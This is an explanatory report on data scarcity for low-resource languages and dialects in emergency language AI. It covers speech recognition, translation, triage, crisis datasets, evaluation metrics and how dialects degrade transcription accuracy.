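# Data scarcity and curation for low-resource languages and dialects in emergency AI

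## What does language AI do in an emergency, and what is a low-resource language?

Language AI is software that processes human speech and writing. It turns recordings into text, translates, sorts messages by topic or urgency, and picks out names. Emergency call centres, weather agencies and aid organisations use it because a disaster produces more messages, in more languages, than their staff can handle. The software learns from examples of language, which are plentiful for English but almost nonexistent for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A language with so few examples is called *low-resource*. The shortage is especially serious in disasters because, as Rocca, Tamagnone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Natural language processing for humanitarian action*, humanitarian crises often strike people who speak these languages.

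### Messages coming in

In a hypothetical flood, a river bursts its banks overnight in a district where officials work in English and many residents speak another language at home. By morning, people are calling and texting the emergency number and posting on social media, and the district has to turn these calls and messages into a list of who needs a boat, where, and how soon.

Speech recognition first turns the phone calls into text. Developers train it on hours of recorded speech with exact transcripts. Some American call centres already use it during live calls. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)* (2025), an infographic from CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes tools that transcribe a call while the caller is still speaking and alert staff when an emergency keyword comes up. Before transcription, a person or a program has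 to identify the caller's language. Language identification software learns from recordings and texts labelled by language. Rocca and colleagues warn that even this step can be hard among displaced people or in areas with many languages.

The next step is translation, here into English for the responders. A machine translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A competitive system needs millions of these examples, according to *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). Emergency lines need this kind of translation every day. In New Orleans, call-takers use AI transcription and translation during the critical opening of a call, before a human interpreter joins, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of case studies from NTIA, the US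 telecommunications agency. Bengaluru, in southern India, added a multilingual voice system to its 112 emergency line in spring 2026. Of nearly 2,000 calls a day that needed action, about 100 to 200 had been in languages the call handlers did not know, cioNetworks reported in *Bengaluru City Police Launches AI-Powered Multilingual Support on Namma 112 Helpline* (2026).

Once the messages are in text, software can sort them by how quickly they need a response. This is called urgency classification, or triage, and the software is trained on real calls or posts that people have labelled. The labels vary with the purpose. CrisisBench, a collection of disaster tweets that Rocca and colleagues describe, has labels for relevance, for whether the writer wants or offers aid, and for the type of need. *BanglaMM-Disaster* (2025) contains 5,037 social media posts from Bangladesh in nine disaster categories.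 A poor choice of labels limits the whole system. *Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (2025) notes that one early dataset covered posts that held either a request or an offer. Those categories don't fit a post that contains both, such as one from a resident who offers a boat but needs fuel. Call centres also use this kind of sorting. In April 2024 the AI system in Monterey County, California, took 9,635 calls and handled 2,920 of them as non-emergencies without a human call-taker, according to the county's 911 director in NTIA's case studies.

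Rescue crews also need a location, but very few posts carry coordinates. Sapru (2025), in *GeoSense-AI*, cites a figure of 0.36 per cent for tweets in India. Software therefore has to find the location in the text. Sapru's system splits hashtags such as #ChennaiFloods into their parts, looks for names that follow words like "near" or "in", and checks which names are grammatically close to a word like "flood". It then looks up each candidate in a gazetteer, a list of place names with their coordinates.

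*SAVITR* (2018), an earlier Indian system of similar design, took place names from GeoNames, which lists 449,973 places in India but no roads or buildings. OpenStreetMap includes roads and buildings, but its list is about 530 times larger and slows a live system down. With either list, a system can confuse ordinary words with place names, such as "song", which is also a place in Sikkim. The local nickname for a riverside settlement may not be on any list, and a name garbled by speech recognition will not match any entry.

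People have done this work without software. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, volunteers in the United States collected tweets and text messages and placed them, largely by hand, on an online map that relief agencies on the ground used extensively. Automation makes the work faster, but each automated step relies on the previous step's output, so a word lost in transcription stays lost in the translation, the urgency ranking and the search for an address.

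### Messages going out

The district also has to send its residents warnings before the water peaks, and aid forms and advice about wells and fevers afterwards. These messages have to be translated from English, and the quality can differ a good deal from that of translation into English. According to the US National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations*, a forecast office issues a text in English, AI models translate it automatically, and the translations go online in near real time. As of December 2025, the project covered Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, and about a quarter of forecast offices took part, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited English.

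The training data for this flow is also a parallel corpus, which people must first produce. Forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had been translating weather bulletins for over three decades. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman et al., 2025) describes how the Weather Service and LILT, a translation company, trained a Spanish model on pairs of English and Spanish bulletins from the 2017–2020 hurricane seasons. Forecasters then corrected the model's drafts, and the system stored each corrected sentence for reuse. A language with no archive of translated bulletins lacks this starting point. A weather archive is also of limited use for other outgoing messages, since a model trained on bulletins about wind speeds and storm surge may have seen very little about cholera or compensation claims.

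### Training, fine-tuning and testing

All these systems are trained in much the same way. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and gradually changes the numbers to bring the output closer to the right answer. Large language models do most of their training by predicting a missing word, or the next word, in ordinary text. This requires no human labels, so unlabelled text counts as a resource.

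Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, specialised dataset, such as hurricane bulletins. Testing means running the finished model on examples kept out of training and comparing its output with human answers. A language with little data therefore lacks material both to build a system and to test whether it works.

### How the scores work

Tests of speech recognition usually report the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software inserts enough words.

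Suppose a caller in a flood says, "My neighbour, grey house, is not breathing, hurry." One system writes "neighbor" and "gray". That is two substitutions in eight words, an error rate of 25 per cent, but any dispatcher would understand the message. Another system spells every word correctly but drops "not". Its error rate is only 12.5 per cent, but a dispatcher would read that the neighbour is breathing. Testers can allow for spelling differences in English because it has an agreed list of variants. Many languages and most dialects have no agreed spelling, so harmless differences raise the error rate.

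Translation tests compare a machine's version with a human one. BLEU, the best-known score, starts from the share of the machine's single words, word pairs, three-word runs and four-word runs that also occur in the human version. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the machine's version is too short. Now let the caller speak another language, and let the same two English texts be machine translations. For the version without "not", the four shares are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4, with a geometric mean of 0.71. The penalty for producing seven words where the human translator has eight is 0.87, and the product is 0.61, which researchers usually write as 61 out of 100. The harmless version scores 54. (In practice researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where a single sentence weighs little.)

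BLEU gives no credit for a near miss, so "neighbor" in place of "neighbors" is as wrong as "banana". The chrF scores give partial credit by comparing sequences of letters. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) added whole words to the comparison. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* describes the usual version, which compares sequences of one to six characters, single words and word pairs. The score combines precision P (how much of the machine's version occurs in the human one) with recall R (how much of the human version occurs in the machine's) as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight.

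| Machine output | Word error rate | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| my neighbor gray house is not breathing hurry | 25% | 54 | 78 |
| my neighbour grey house is breathing hurry | 12.5% | 61 | 85 |

The letters raise the first version's score from 54 to 78, but all three scores still rank the dangerous output above the safe one. These scores are useful for comparing systems over thousands of sentences, but they are a poor guide to whether any one message is safe to act on.

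### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with too little usable digital text, recorded speech or labelled data to train and test a reliable system. However, *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 research papers and found no agreed definition of the term. Data was the most common criterion, but others included funding, a lack of trained linguists, missing software tools and the community's say over what gets built. Community control can shrink a dataset for good reasons. One project recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha (Mohawk) speech but kept only about three and a half hours after community members said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died.

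The most widely used scale of language resources comes from Joshi and colleagues. They sorted languages into six classes by counting each language's labelled datasets in two large research catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
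| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, "Underdogs" | A great deal of text, less labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

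Classes 0 to 2, where data is scarce or absent, include 98 per cent of the languages and about 2.3 billion people. A low-resource language can have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali has 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and two datasets.

The scale is rough. It counts datasets regardless of size, and it dates from 2020, so data collected since then will have moved some languages to a different class. It also gives each language a single class, so a language can rank high because its standard form is well documented, even if some of its dialects have no data.

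### Where a dialect ends and a language begins

A dialect, or variety, is a regional or social form of a language with its own sounds, words or grammar, often without a standard spelling. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Marathi, a major language of western India. "My name is Pushpak" is *Maza nav Pushpak ahe* in the standard form and *maa naav Pushpak haay* in the Samvedi dialect. The word order is the same, but three of the four words differ, so a perfect transcript of the Samvedi sentence would have a word error rate of 75 per cent if scored against the standard form.

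Whether a variety counts as a language or a dialect depends largely on borders, schools, official recognition and how its community sees itself, not just on whether speakers understand each other. Speakers of Aomori and Okinawan cannot understand each other, yet both varieties are commonly counted as dialects of Japanese. Danish and Norwegian count as separate languages, although their speakers can largely understand each other. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026), a project that recorded the minority languages of Bangladesh, lists Telugu and Madrasi Telugu separately to preserve the social distinction between two communities. The number of languages in the world also depends on such choices. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) merged dialects and alternative names in Ethnologue, the standard catalogue, which reduced its 7,139 entries to 6,420.

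Official status tends to bring a language schoolbooks, newspapers and an agreed spelling, which later become training data. When officials class a variety as a dialect, its speakers are more likely to get software made for the standard language, whether or not it works for them.

Regional vocabulary is a problem even for Spanish, which is at the top of the resource scale. San Juan's forecasters had long written *tronada* for "thunderstorm". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that when the Weather Service prepared a Spanish model for the whole country, it asked bilingual staff of different backgrounds about the word and found that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise it. The model now uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*.

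## Why is there so little emergency data in most languages?

Crisis data is text or speech from or about emergencies, such as calls, messages, warnings and health advice. Most languages have hardly any of it, partly because little writing or recorded speech exists in them at all. Crisis data is also hard to collect and label because agencies keep calls private, platforms charge for access to posts, and a flood is usually over before anyone can label the messages about it.

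### Languages that people mostly speak

Ghana has more than 84 languages. English is the official language and the one used in classrooms, but most Ghanaians use Twi, Ewe, Ga or another local language in daily life. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues, 2026) notes that many African cultures rely on oral tradition, which leaves few documents to collect.

A volunteer-driven project with funding from Google produced 41,513 sentence pairs, each in English and one of five Ghanaian languages. Twi had 14,875 pairs and Ewe about 5,000, while a competitive translation system needs millions. Much of the text also has little to do with emergencies, since the sources include Wikipedia and *Oliver Twist*. The project kept only sentences with a subject, a verb and a complement, and left out very short ones and those that start with a pronoun, which excludes sentences like "We are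 on the roof".

When a language has no agreed spelling, even the existing text is harder to find and to learn from. Arabic has a standard written form, but its dialects do not, and people who tweet in dialect tend to spell by ear. *Kawārith* (Alharbi and Lee, 2021), a collection of Arabic tweets about disasters, gives five spellings of a single dialect word for "not yet". A search for one spelling misses posts that use the other four, and a model that learns from word counts counts one common word as five rare ones. Alharbi and Lee also needed a list of very frequent dialect words to filter out before identifying a text's topic. They found no suitable list, so they compiled 405 words themselves.

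Companies have little reason to pay for emergency data in most languages. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together offer translation for fewer than 200 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, according to Lewis, Zhu and colleagues in *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (2025). When a language's speakers have little money, companies can expect few customers, and fewer still for emergency software, which people may need for only a few days a year. The likely users are aid groups and local governments, which often have very limited resources, according to Ticona and Anastasopoulos in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026).

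### Calls and posts out of reach

Crisis data is also scarce in languages with plenty of other text. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) reports a lack of parallel crisis text even for Italian and English. The survey *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) describes a disaster dataset in which Spanish and Italian count as low-resource languages.

Much of the missing data is in recorded phone calls, which agencies have good reason not to share. A recording contains a voice, often a name and an address, and sometimes a caller in severe distress. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) used calls to a national lifeline in Lebanon, and the recordings never left the helpline. Speech recognition ran on site, and the analysts received only redacted Arabic text. This protected the callers and still allowed the research, but nobody outside the helpline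 can use the recordings to train software on Levantine Arabic, the dialect of the calls. The analysts also cannot check the text against the recordings, so transcription errors remain in their data. Some developers hire actors instead, but most emergency speech collections are in French or English, according to *TaigiSpeech* (2026).

Social media posts are easier to get, so researchers have relied on them heavily. Of the 91 datasets that Lewis and colleagues found in papers from 2020 to 2024, 63 came entirely from Twitter, now X. Twitter opened a special access programme for academics in 2021 and ended it in 2023, according to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025). Academics used to get a million tweets a month free. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports a price of 5,000 dollars for the same amount, which only the richest institutions can afford. According to *X/Twitter*, NetLab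 UFRJ's assessment of access to the platform's data, a cheaper plan offered 15,000 posts for 200 dollars a month, and X's move to pay-per-use prices in 2026 did not fundamentally change the situation. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) reports that Facebook and Reddit have also closed off much of their data.

Existing collections also shrink over time. Twitter did not allow the text of large collections to be republished, so researchers shared lists of tweet ID numbers, and each new user had to download the tweets again. For *IDRISI-RA*, a dataset of Arabic place names, Suwaileh, Imran and Elsayed (2023) tried to download 6,182 tweets from Alharbi and Lee's Kawarith collection and recovered only 4,593. At 5,000 dollars a month for a million tweets, downloading all 1.66 million tweets in Kawarith again would take two months and cost 10,000 dollars.

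European law may reopen part of X to researchers. The European Commission fined the company 120 million euros in December 2025, in part for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 the Commission announced that X had agreed to improve their access (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the improvement is secure. The law covers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, so a team studying floods in Sudan may not qualify.

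### Crises that end too soon

A disaster can produce a great deal of text in a low-resource language within hours. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, over 80 per cent of them in Haitian Kreyòl, according to Lewis and colleagues. Such messages become training data only if someone saves them and people who know the language label them.

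Tweets about an emergency have to be collected quickly. When Alharbi and Lee collected theirs, Twitter's search tool reached back only seven days, so a team that began two weeks after a flood would have missed the whole first week. Alharbi and Lee started with trending hashtags, or with the type of hazard and the place, then searched again with any new hashtags in the results until no more turned up.

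Labelling takes longer. Seven graduate students volunteered to mark the place names in IDRISI-RA. Each had to be a citizen of the affected country or know it well, and had to pass a quiz on 20 tweets. They still disagreed about Hafr Albatin in Saudi Arabia, which one student marked as a city and another as a province. (Both were right.)

By the time people finish labelling data, the emergency has usually passed. ALRashdi and O'Keefe (2022), in *Domain Adaptation for Arabic Crisis Response*, note that a new crisis has no human-labelled data. Models trained on earlier crises are an imperfect substitute because disasters differ in location, timing and how people respond on social media.

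### No data, no tools

These shortages reinforce each other. Gyamfi and colleagues describe a cycle in which the lack of digital resources holds back tools, the lack of tools discourages investment, and the language stays low-resource. Someone whose phone has no keyboard or spelling aid for their language may also write in English or French instead, which leaves even less text in the local language for future data collection.

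Alharbi and Lee's collection shows how a language filter can leave emergency messages out of a dataset. It includes only tweets that Twitter had tagged as Arabic, but people in Lebanon also tweet in English and in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The collection has 8,585 tweets about Lebanon's 2019 wildfires, compared with 34,315 about Kuwait's 2018 floods. Alharbi and Lee suggest that the filter may explain the low Lebanese numbers. Their data does not show why people chose to write in English or Arabizi, though Arabic keyboards are widely available.

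Haiti is a partial exception to the cycle. People there wrote in Kreyòl even though most aid workers did not speak it, so a lack of tools does not always stop people from writing in their own language.

### What researchers have worked on

To measure where research effort has gone, Lewis and colleagues searched for English-language papers from January 2020 to December 2024 about language software and social media in crises. They found 1,256 and kept 355 after removing duplicates, older papers and those off the topic. Of these, 91 were about building datasets, 215 were about building systems, and 26 described applications for real emergencies, though it is unclear how many of those applications the crisis community has adopted.

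The 215 system papers covered 292 systems, and 202 of these (69 per cent) did classification, such as deciding what type of disaster a post describes. Forty systems picked out names, relations or events, 19 looked for topics and 11 worked on locations. Only one of the 355 papers was about machine translation. This is surprising, since translation would let the many English classifiers work on messages in other languages. Twenty of the datasets cover several languages, but none pairs social media posts with their translations. The survey leaves out crisis translation that does not involve social media, such as TICO-19, a set of COVID-19 texts in dozens of languages, so the count makes translation look somewhat more neglected than it is.

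Of the 89 datasets that contain text, 47 (53 per cent) are in English only. The other single-language datasets the survey lists are in Arabic, Chinese, French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, all languages with plenty of newspapers and schoolbooks.

Lewis and colleagues compared this with where disasters happen, using a record of 11,360 natural disasters from 1995 to 2022. They looked at about 18 of the worst by deaths or injuries. Two struck in India and Pakistan, where English is an official language, and one in Sri Lanka, where it is semi-official. Even in those countries, many of the people most at risk do not speak English.

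The comparison is rough, because ranking disasters by deaths or injuries leaves out the many smaller ones, and the survey missed datasets whose papers were written in other languages. But English accounts for more than half of the text datasets, and it is an official or semi-official language where only about a sixth of the worst disasters struck. The missing papers are unlikely to close so wide a gap.

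### What exists

Much of the public data comes from a few collections. CrisisNLP's repository, *Resources for Research on Crisis Informatics Topics*, offers many of them, including a tweet dataset also called CrisisNLP. *CrisisBench* (2020) merged that dataset with seven others. Domain experts matched the different sets of labels by hand, so that "building damaged" in one dataset became "infrastructure and utilities damage". The team also removed duplicate tweets, because having the same tweet in both the training and test data inflates a system's score.

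*HUMAID-NER* (2026) describes HumAID, a separate collection, as the most comprehensive set of disaster tweets in English. *HumSet* (Fekih, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2022) uses reports and news articles instead of tweets.

| Dataset | Size | Languages | Emergencies | How people made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisNLP | About 52,000 tweets | Mostly English, some Spanish and French | 19 crises, 2013–2015 | Volunteers and paid workers labelled tweets by type of information |
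| CrisisBench | 166,098 tweets | 94% English | Many types, from eight datasets | Researchers merged existing datasets and removed duplicates |
| HumAID | About 77,000 tweets | English | 19 disasters, 2016–2019 | People sorted tweets into ten humanitarian categories |
| HumSet | 148,621 passages from 16,857 documents | English 61%, French 20%, Spanish 18% | 46 aid operations, 2018–2021 | Aid analysts tagged passages in reports and news |
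| Kawarith | 1,658,795 tweets, over 12,000 with labels | Arabic, several dialects | 22 crises, 2018–2020, including floods, bombings, wildfires and COVID-19 | Alharbi and Lee searched Twitter by hashtag and keyword |
| IDRISI-RA | 4,593 tweets with human labels, 1.2 million with machine labels | Arabic, 87% in the standard form | 7 crises with human labels, 22 with machine labels | Students and software marked place names |
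| BanglaMM-Disaster | 5,037 posts with images | Bangla | Nine disaster categories, Bangladesh, 2020–2023 | Two native speakers labelled every post |

Dataset totals overstate how much emergency data exists in languages other than English. Of the 156,899 tweets with language tags in CrisisBench, only about 8,700 are in a language other than English. More than half of Kawarith consists of duplicates, most of them retweets. Counting each text once leaves roughly 429,000 tweets, 251,000 of which are about COVID-19. Without duplicates, its collection on the 2018 floods in Qurayyat, Saudi Arabia, shrinks from 9,731 tweets to 885.

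Data labelled as Arabic can contain little dialect. Suwaileh and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the 4,593 human-labelled tweets and found that about 87 per cent were in Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in schools and newspapers, leaving about 600 in dialect. Over a quarter of those are Egyptian, while Iraqi and Syrian Arabic have about four tweets each.

Fourteen of HumSet's aid operations were in Africa and eight in Asia, but all its documents are in English, French or Spanish. Humanitarian organisations and journalists wrote most of them, so the dataset is much more useful for software that helps analysts read reports than for software that has to understand a frightened person's text message.

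Datasets added since 2025 have widened the range of languages only slightly. *BanglaMM-Disaster* is a Bangla collection of text and images. Two annotators with expertise in emergency response labelled its posts independently, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) mentions a second such collection in Bangla, BanglaCalamityMMD. *HUMAID-NER*, from September 2026, is another set of English tweets.

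### What is missing

Epidemics have far more multilingual data than other hazards. Lewis and colleagues list 11 datasets as "multi" without naming their languages, and seven of these are about COVID-19. One pandemic collection in the CrisisNLP repository has more than two billion tweets. There is much less multilingual data on natural disasters. It includes a set of tweets with urgency labels in English, Odia and Sinhala, and the language packs of LORELEI, an American research programme that covered 31 languages besides English.

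Parallel text is even more lopsided. Ticona and Anastasopoulos write that the research literature has no parallel corpora for crises other than epidemics. Even for health, OpenWHO, a 2025 corpus from the World Health Organization's online courses, has only about 200 sentences in each of its nine low-resource languages.

Their statement is now a little too strong, since Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) published 1,000 warnings about fires, storms and other hazards in five European languages in *CrisiLangs*. Weather agencies also have parallel text, such as the hurricane bulletins used to build the US National Weather Service's Spanish model, but only in languages they already translate into. None of this helps speakers of Ganda, a major language of Uganda. Developers can test how well a system translates COVID-19 texts into Ganda but have no comparable public test for landslide warnings.

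Speech is the scarcest form of data. In Lewis and colleagues' survey, 81 of the 91 datasets contain only text and just two include audio. None of the datasets in the table has speech. This matters most for languages that are mainly spoken rather than written, because their speakers are more likely to call for help than to post about it. Text messages to emergency lines are also largely missing, although responders are more likely to act on them than on tweets.

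LT4CPR, a project at George Mason University and the University of Washington, is addressing part of this gap by building speech translation datasets for under-resourced languages in crisis settings, along with social media datasets for writing situation reports. Its US National Science Foundation grant runs until September 2027.

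## Why does a system that supports a language fail on its dialects?

A company that lists Arabic among its supported languages has often built and tested its software mainly on the standard form. Some companies let customers choose a region, but the choice may make little difference. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) sent recordings to eleven dictation systems, then repeated part of the test with the regional codes that three of the companies offer, such as one for Saudi Arabia. The transcript was the same for 131 of 140 clips, and none of the worst transcripts changed.

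Speech recognition software uses the sounds in a recording and the word sequences that were common in its training data. Dialect speech can differ from the standard form in both its sounds and its word sequences.

### Different sounds

In Chittagong, in south-eastern Bangladesh, people often pronounce *p* as *f*, so *map*, the Bangla word for "measure", becomes *maf*. In standard Bangla *maf* means "forgiveness", and software trained on the standard form may well write that instead. Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, describe many such shifts across ten regions. (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.)

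A regional accent can be enough to make a speech recognition system get a place name wrong. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, ran five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester through a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model. It transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and its errors included "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". It transcribed "Leicester" correctly 8 times out of 13, and sometimes wrote "less time" instead. A program that searches transcripts for place names would find none in "profile" and the wrong one in "Brazil".

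Most single sound changes do less damage. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers, who sometimes say "tes'" for "test". All five systems were less likely to transcribe such a word exactly. But the error rate for the whole sentence rose by at most about three percentage points, and for four of the five systems that rise disappeared when Mojarad and Tang counted each sentence only once.

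### Different words

Differences in vocabulary are harder for a system to handle. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested models on four hours of children's stories that professional speakers had read in the dialects of seven Bavarian regions for a public broadcaster. The models had to write down the dialect speech in Standard German. Whisper large-v3, the best model tested, had a word error rate of 31 per cent on the dialect stories and 9 per cent on similar stories in Standard German.

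To find the source of the errors, researchers compared dialect and standard transcripts of 305 sentences word by word, then checked what Whisper had written for each word.

| How the dialect differs from Standard German | Share of words | Whisper right | Valid alternative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 45% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Pronunciation or word ending | 47% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Article before a name ("the Mathilda") | 3% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
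| Word order | 1% | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| A different word or phrase | 2% | 8% | 30% | 63% |

Dialect-specific word choices make up only 2 per cent of the words but occur in 23 per cent of the sentences, and Whisper got 63 per cent of these word choices wrong. In one story, a character tells everyone to spread out and search for Mathilda's coin. In a real emergency, those instructions would tell a rescue team what to do, but Whisper turned "spread out" into *Ausschwärmer* ("swarmers") and "search" into *Lesung* ("reading").

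The 63 per cent figure comes from a small sample of roughly 80 words. The recordings are also about as easy as dialect speech gets, with trained readers and no background noise.

### Different grammar

African American English often leaves out "is" and "are", as in "She happy". In Mojarad and Tang's test, all five systems had error rates about 10 to 14 points higher on sentences without the verb. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the increase from a missing verb was not consistently smaller for them.

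Some of these errors may be harmless. If a speaker says "She happy" and the software writes "She is happy", the added word produces an error rate of 50 per cent, but the meaning is intact. A speaker who drops "is" may also use other dialect features in the same sentence, so the missing verb may not cause all the errors.

An older result seems to point to sounds instead. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for African American speakers as for white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, where grammar cannot explain it. Both results can hold if many small differences in sound add up over a conversation, while a missing verb causes many errors but only in the sentences that lack it.

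Differences in grammar matter most when they affect negation. In Chittagong the negative often comes before the verb, so "I don't go" is *ai no jai*, where standard Bangla has *ami jai na*. Software trained on standard Bangla learns to place the negative after the verb. An error can also add a negative that the speaker never said. One of Harrington and colleagues' speakers said "I were like, just messing about", and the transcript read "I don't like just messing about".

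### Unsettled spelling and mixed languages

Inconsistent spelling also makes training harder, because it splits one common word into several rare ones. *Dialect Matters* (2026) examined this in varieties of Indian languages, such as Gondi and Thethi, by measuring the share of words that appeared only once in the transcripts. Error rates tended to rise with that share. This only suggests that spelling is responsible, because a rich vocabulary also produces many words that appear only once.

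People also switch between languages, often in the middle of a sentence. Several of the Bradford and Leicester speakers have a Punjabi background, and the software transcribed "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, as "good monkey". It turned a remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford into "You can do it in Brazil", a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

Setting a system to a single language can make it miss speech in another. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in other languages. With only English selected, Google's Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted Whisper lost the non-English part in 86 to 99 per cent of the recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33 to 46 per cent. Three other systems lost it in at most 20 per cent even on the English-only setting, so the problem is partly a design choice. The joined clips came from different speakers with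 a short pause between them, so the results might differ for natural switching. But a call centre that fixes the language at the start of a call should check what happens when a frightened caller switches to another.

### The pull of the standard form

Most training data is in the standard form of the language. According to research that Mojarad and Tang cite, African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. When the sounds in a recording fit no known word well, speech recognition software tends to choose a word that was frequent in training, usually a standard one.

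The German test offers a rough check of this explanation. Whisper includes a component that predicts the next word from the words before it, and its output was nearly always closer to Standard German than to the dialect. Two other model families, XLS-R and MMS, have no such component, and their spelling stayed closer to what the speakers had said. They also made more errors. (The models differ in other ways too, so this is not a clean experiment.)

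Dipto and colleagues measured how accurately speech recognition transcribes Bangla dialect words. Their collection, Ben-10, holds 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 people. A linguist picked 5 to 10 sentences per region and marked the dialect words, and the team counted how many were transcribed exactly. A Whisper model trained on standard Bangla got between 1 and 9 per cent of them right, depending on the region. It often wrote nothing, or a similar-sounding standard word. In Habiganj, *khisudin* ("a few days") became *prithibir* ("of the world").

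After further training on Ben-10, the same model got 16 to 53 per cent of the dialect words right. Its overall word error rate fell from 81 to 70 per cent, which is still far too high for an emergency line. The amount of training data explains only part of the difference between regions. Sylhet had the most data, 13.5 hours, and the best result. Tangail had the second-best result with under five hours, and Kishoreganj had the worst with nearly eight. Tangail's speech is closer to the standard and has far fewer words missing from standard collections. The sample is tiny, and the exact-match rule probably understates success in dialects without settled spelling.

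The same pull towards the standard language occurs in Arabic. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) describe a speech recogniser that their company, EchoNova, built for customer-service calls. Just under half of its dialect-labelled Arabic training audio is Modern Standard Arabic, and less than 2 per cent is Lebanese. In the Lebanese test recordings, the software replaced *ktir* ("a lot") with the standard *kathir* 265 times, and *hayda* ("this") with *hadha* 126 times. A dispatcher would understand these substitutions, but the software also tended to drop a letter from certain verbs, which turns "he becomes" into "I become" and could change who is reported as ill.

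### Dialects of large languages

Arabic and Chinese are both in the top class of Joshi and colleagues' resource scale, so they show how dialects fare when the standard form has plenty of data. Mansoor and colleagues ran 20 clips of each Arabic variety through the eleven dictation systems on their default settings. Error rates were 2.6 to 14.3 per cent for Modern Standard Arabic, 27.7 to 39.1 per cent for Saudi Arabic and 48.8 to 61.8 per cent for Emirati. On 14 of the 20 Emirati clips, every system got more than 30 per cent of the words wrong, so changing supplier would not have solved the problem.

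Part of the gap arises because the standard clips were read sentences and the dialect clips were not. Khaled and colleagues also tested Emirati, on different and longer recordings, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 24.9 per cent. Its live version had an error rate of 48.8 per cent in Mansoor and colleagues' test. The size of the problem evidently depends a lot on the recordings, but Gemini did far better on Modern Standard Arabic in both tests, with error rates of 8.0 and 2.6 per cent.

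A setting that improves transcription in one language can also make it worse in another. ElevenLabs, one of the companies in the dictation test, offers an option that removes fillers and repeated words. The option cut the error rate on quiet English from 12.8 to 5.1 per cent but raised it on Saudi Arabic from 34.8 to 66.0 per cent, so an agency that tried it only in English would have turned it on.

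*Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that covered 16 Chinese dialect groups. Written Chinese has no spaces, so the competition used character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but counts characters. The top three teams averaged about 5 per cent on the dialects of Shaanxi, Wuhan and the north-east, but 22 per cent on Chaoshan and 31 per cent on Hakka (*kejia* in Mandarin), two varieties of southern China.

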